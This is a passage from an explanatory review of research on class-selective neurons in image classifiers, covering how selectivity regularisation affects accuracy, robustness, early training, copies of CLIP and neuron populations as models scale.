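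Training for greater selectivity significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at 0.1, the smallest positive value tested. At a strength of 2, networks trained against selectivity were about 6% more accurate than networks trained for it.

The effect also depended on the layer. Applying a negative α to only the first three layers gave ResNet18 much of the benefit, but applying it to only the last three improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percent at best and lowered ResNet20's. Increasing selectivity in the last three layers reduced accuracy in both networks, even though those layers are closest to the class-selective output.

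### Selectivity hidden in combinations of neurons

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for good classification. One objection is that a network could lower its CSI by spreading the same selectivity over several neurons. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, and neuron Q has 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. With only these two classes, each neuron has a CSI of 0.33. But the combination 2P − Q is 3 for cats and 0 for dogs, which gives a CSI of 1. The next layer can compute this combination with its weights, so it can still use the selectivity that P and Q lack individually.

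To check for this, they compared layers with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which measures how different two sets of activations are while ignoring rotations, shifts and other reversible linear changes. If the regulariser had only mixed the neurons, a regularised network should differ from an ordinary one no more than from another regularised network. The regularised networks differed more from ordinary ones at every negative α in ResNet20, and at every negative α except −0.1 in ResNet18.

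They also searched for the rotation of each layer's activations that gave the highest average CSI. As the penalty on selectivity grew, rotation could recover less selectivity, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the amount stayed about the same at all penalty strengths. In those layers, the regulariser may have mainly moved selectivity from individual neurons into combinations of them. The search covered only rotations, so other combinations could contain more selectivity.

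A network could also lower its CSI by raising its neurons' resting levels, without changing the differences between classes. The best evidence that this doesn't explain the whole effect is Leavitt and Morcos's finding that precision fell along with the CSI. Raising a neuron's resting level adds a constant to all its responses, which can't lower precision because the same images still produce the strongest responses.

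Class information may also lie in where a feature map is active. A map that is active at the top left for cats and at the bottom right for dogs can have the same average for both, and the next convolutional layer can still distinguish them. The index can't detect this kind of selectivity because it averages each map before comparing classes. A low average CSI therefore shows that the overall strength of the neurons' responses hardly depends on class, but their maps may still contain class information.

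### Raising the index by falling nearly silent

A positive α has a different loophole, because training can raise a neuron's CSI by making it respond to almost no pictures. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for a tenth of cat pictures and 2 for the other cat pictures. For pictures of other classes, its activation is 2 for half and 0 for the rest. Its mean activation is 2.2 for cats and 1.0 for the other classes, so its CSI is 0.38. If training lowers its bias by 2, it responds only to that tenth of cat pictures, with an activation of 2, and its CSI rises to 1.

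The unweighted index rises after this change, even though the neuron now responds to only 10% of the images in its preferred class. The coverage-weighted index drops from 0.38 to 0.10. But it would be hard to use in a training loss, because coverage is a count of active images. A tiny change in a network weight usually leaves that count the same, so its gradient is usually zero and can't guide training. A graded measure of coverage would avoid this problem.

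Leavitt and Morcos's counts of the images that activate each neuron show that near-silence doesn't explain the first losses in accuracy. In ResNet18, neurons that were inactive for at least half the images made up more than 10% of the total only when α reached 10, and by then accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. ResNet20 had more such neurons, but at α = 0.7 most of its neurons still responded to over 80% of images, and accuracy was already 5% lower. At larger positive values of α in ResNet20, precision no longer rose consistently with the CSI, which suggests that some neurons had raised their CSI by becoming nearly silent.

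Dead neurons were another concern in ResNet20. Once a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every training image, training can no longer change its weights, so the network permanently loses some capacity. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with leaky ReLUs, which still allow learning when the input is negative. No neurons died, but accuracy fell almost as much as before.

### Natural corruptions and adversarial attacks

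Test accuracy on clean images doesn't show how well a network classifies damaged ones. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used the same regulariser to test two kinds of robustness. One was robustness to natural corruptions, which they tested on versions of Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with changes such as blur or altered brightness, each at five levels of severity.

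Training ResNet18 to be less selective (α = −2) raised its average accuracy on the corrupted Tiny ImageNet images to 17%, from 13.5% with ordinary training, with gains for all 15 types of corruption. Reducing selectivity also improved accuracy for 14 of 15 types in ResNet50 and 14 of 19 in ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Training ResNet18 to be more selective made no difference to its accuracy up to about α = 1 and lowered it beyond that.

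Part of the gain could come from better accuracy on clean images. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, an earlier version of the study, corrected for this by dividing accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. Lower selectivity still helped with 12 of 15 types of corruption in ResNet18 and 15 of 19 in ResNet20. The benefit is therefore real but modest, and a network that classifies 17% of corrupted images correctly is still far from robust.

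An adversarial attack is a small change designed to make a particular network fail. The simplest attack in the study, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x),

where x is the image and ε the size of the change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such a step many times, with a limit on the total change to each pixel. Both attacks need full access to the network's weights.

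More selectivity helped here. Under very weak attacks, the less selective ResNet18 networks had higher accuracy because they were more accurate without an attack. As the attacks grew stronger, the order reversed, and the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy. ResNet50 showed the same pattern. The two most selective ResNet20 networks fit the pattern less well, probably because they were already inaccurate on clean images. The main text plots these results but doesn't quantify the advantage.

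Leavitt and Morcos offer an explanation based on how easily an attacker can influence the neurons. They measured how strongly each neuron's activation reacts to small changes in the pixels, and how much this sensitivity varies between images. A neuron with sensitivities of 0, 0 and 6 to three images has the same average as one with 2, 2 and 2, but an attacker can influence it through only one of the images. Sensitivity varied more in selective networks, so an attack on any one image could exploit fewer responsive neurons. The selective networks' outputs also changed less when the input changed slightly.

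Training for robustness also changed selectivity. Training on images altered by PGD attacks raised the average CSI, and stronger attacks raised it more. AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each image, lowered the average CSI by about as much as an α of −0.1 or −0.2. Leavitt and Morcos take this as evidence that selectivity and robustness affect each other, although both training methods also change many other properties of a network.

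A higher CSI therefore goes with some kinds of robustness but not others. It accompanied resistance to misleading features when Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate, and resistance to adversarial attacks in the experiments here, but it made networks worse at handling natural corruptions. Changing α made no clear difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify.

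### Selectivity early in training

If networks work well with little selectivity, why they develop so much of it is a puzzle. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* seeks an explanation by examining the first epochs of ResNet-50's training on ImageNet. During this period, selectivity rises sharply in all four modules, then falls in the first three. Snapshots taken every 1,000 batches show that the rise happens within the first 2,000 batches, or about a fifth of the first epoch.

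Selective neurons also mattered more early in training. At many points in training, the study removed channels from each module, starting with the most selective, and compared the remaining accuracy with the intact network's accuracy at that point. In the first and third modules, this did more damage in the early epochs than in later ones. The trend was less clear in the second module. Removing channels in random order did about the same damage throughout training. However, random removal did more damage than selective removal in these three modules at every epoch, so selective neurons were never more important than average.

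The study then used the regulariser with α = −20 on the first three modules, starting at different times.

| Period of regularisation | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, without stopping | Clearly lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| First four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From any of epochs 1 to 5 onwards | Close to ordinary training |

When regularisation of the same strength began after just one epoch of normal training, the network was almost as accurate as an unregularised one. Weaker penalties did less harm even when applied from the start, and α = −1 made hardly any difference. This agrees with the earlier results, in which moderate penalties from the beginning were harmless or helpful. Encouraging selectivity during the first epochs also lowered accuracy, so the network seems to need roughly the amount of selectivity it develops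 without interference.

### Leftovers of early training

The study interprets the selectivity of neurons in the early and middle layers as left over from early training. It suggests that a new network is almost linear, so its layers all learn much the same thing at first. ResNet-50 also has skip connections, which carry activations past some layers unchanged. An early neuron that responds to one class can therefore contribute almost directly to the answer, as a crude shortcut. Later, better features make these neurons unnecessary, but some of their selectivity remains.

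The activations of early and late modules were very similar during the first few epochs and much less similar afterwards, which fits this account. But similar activations don't prove that the network is nearly linear or that it uses the selective neurons as shortcuts, and the study presents those ideas as speculation.

The recovery after four epochs of regularisation is harder to reconcile with the idea that early selectivity is essential. It suggests that suppressing selectivity delays learning but doesn't cause permanent damage. The network may go through its selective phase later, once the penalty is gone.

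The penalty was also very strong. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9. With α = −20, an average CSI of 0.35 adds 7.0 to the loss, so at the start the penalty could be as large as the entire classification loss. The same penalty was almost harmless after one epoch, so strength alone can't explain the harm. But a network that has already learned useful features may be better able to withstand any large disturbance. A control with an equally strong penalty unrelated to class would help to separate the effect of reducing selectivity from the effect of a large disturbance early in training.

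Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, most classes in the study's training batches have a single image. If the study computed the regulariser on these batches, the penalty would have suppressed any neuron that responded unusually strongly to one image, whether or not the neuron preferred a class. Leavitt and Morcos describe extending the regulariser to datasets with many classes as an open problem.

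Results from smaller networks only partly support the account. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity rose early only in the last two modules, but regularising from the start still did more harm than regularising from epoch 5. All three sizes ended with similar selectivity, from about 0.2–0.3 in the first two modules to 0.7 in the last.

### Selectivity in copies of CLIP

Zhang and colleagues applied their variant of the index to networks with the same design as the image-text network CLIP. They compared untrained networks with copies trained on ImageNet to reproduce CLIP's internal representations, but didn't compare CLIP itself with other networks. The trained copies were more selective, but their selectivity dropped on images that differed from the training data, such as sketches.

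They also explain how selectivity could make a network worse at handling such images. A ReLU neuron that is active for cats and silent for everything else learns only from cat pictures. If many of those have a bright background, training makes the neuron respond to brightness too, even if bright backgrounds are just as common in other pictures. The other pictures can't cancel this effect because they don't activate the neuron. When the background changes, the neuron's response to cats may weaken. Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination and prove that it occurs in a simplified two-layer ReLU network, but not in a linear one. Unlike a spurious feature, the background doesn't predict the class even in the training data.

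The copies had trouble with unfamiliar images. One 50-layer copy was almost as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet (69.9% against 70.4%), but it averaged 31.6% on five altered or unusual test sets, compared with CLIP's 39.4%. The lower selectivity on such images fits the explanation, but it would also be expected if the images were simply harder for the network to tell apart.

The direction of these results, but not their values, can be compared with findings based on the CSI. Both scores compare a neuron's largest class mean with an average, but outputs in the 50-layer networks can be negative, which can push scores on Zhang and colleagues' formula close to 1 even for weak preferences.

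### Groups of neurons that diverge as models grow

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* measures specialisation without using classes. It studies "Rosetta Neurons", which activate in similar patterns across separately trained models. Two neurons in different models count as a match if each is the other's most correlated counterpart. The analysis covers language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion.

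The number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by about 60%. Rosetta Neurons became more specialised as models grew, while the other neurons stayed unspecialised or became less specialised.

The paper's explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents the most important features with their own neurons and the rest as mixtures. A larger network can separate more features, and the important ones more cleanly, but the number of features left in mixtures grows faster than the number it separates. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same important features, but each mixes the others differently.

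None of the paper's measures of specialisation is comparable with the CSI. For language models, the paper measures whether a neuron's output weights point strongly towards a few words or word fragments, which doesn't involve activations. For vision models, GPT-5.4 looked at the 20 images that activated each neuron most and judged whether they shared a single visual feature. A neuron that responds only to fur would pass this test but could have a low CSI. The test also ignores weaker responses, which can make up most of a class mean. The paper treats both measures as indirect evidence.

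One experiment comes closer to testing class selectivity because it uses labelled data. The researchers used the activation of a single Rosetta Neuron that responded to JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. The neuron's F1 score was 0.98. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript text but had no counterpart in other models scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. A single neuron can therefore be an excellent detector, but the researchers chose this one for its response to JavaScript, so the result is weak evidence about typical Rosetta Neurons.

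An average CSI could also hide the divergence between groups. Suppose the CSI of a tenth of a layer's neurons rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as the model grows, while that of the others falls from 0.3 to 0.25. The layer's average drops only from 0.32 to about 0.31. To test whether class selectivity diverges in the same way, researchers would need to compute the CSI separately for the two groups, using the same labelled images at every model size.
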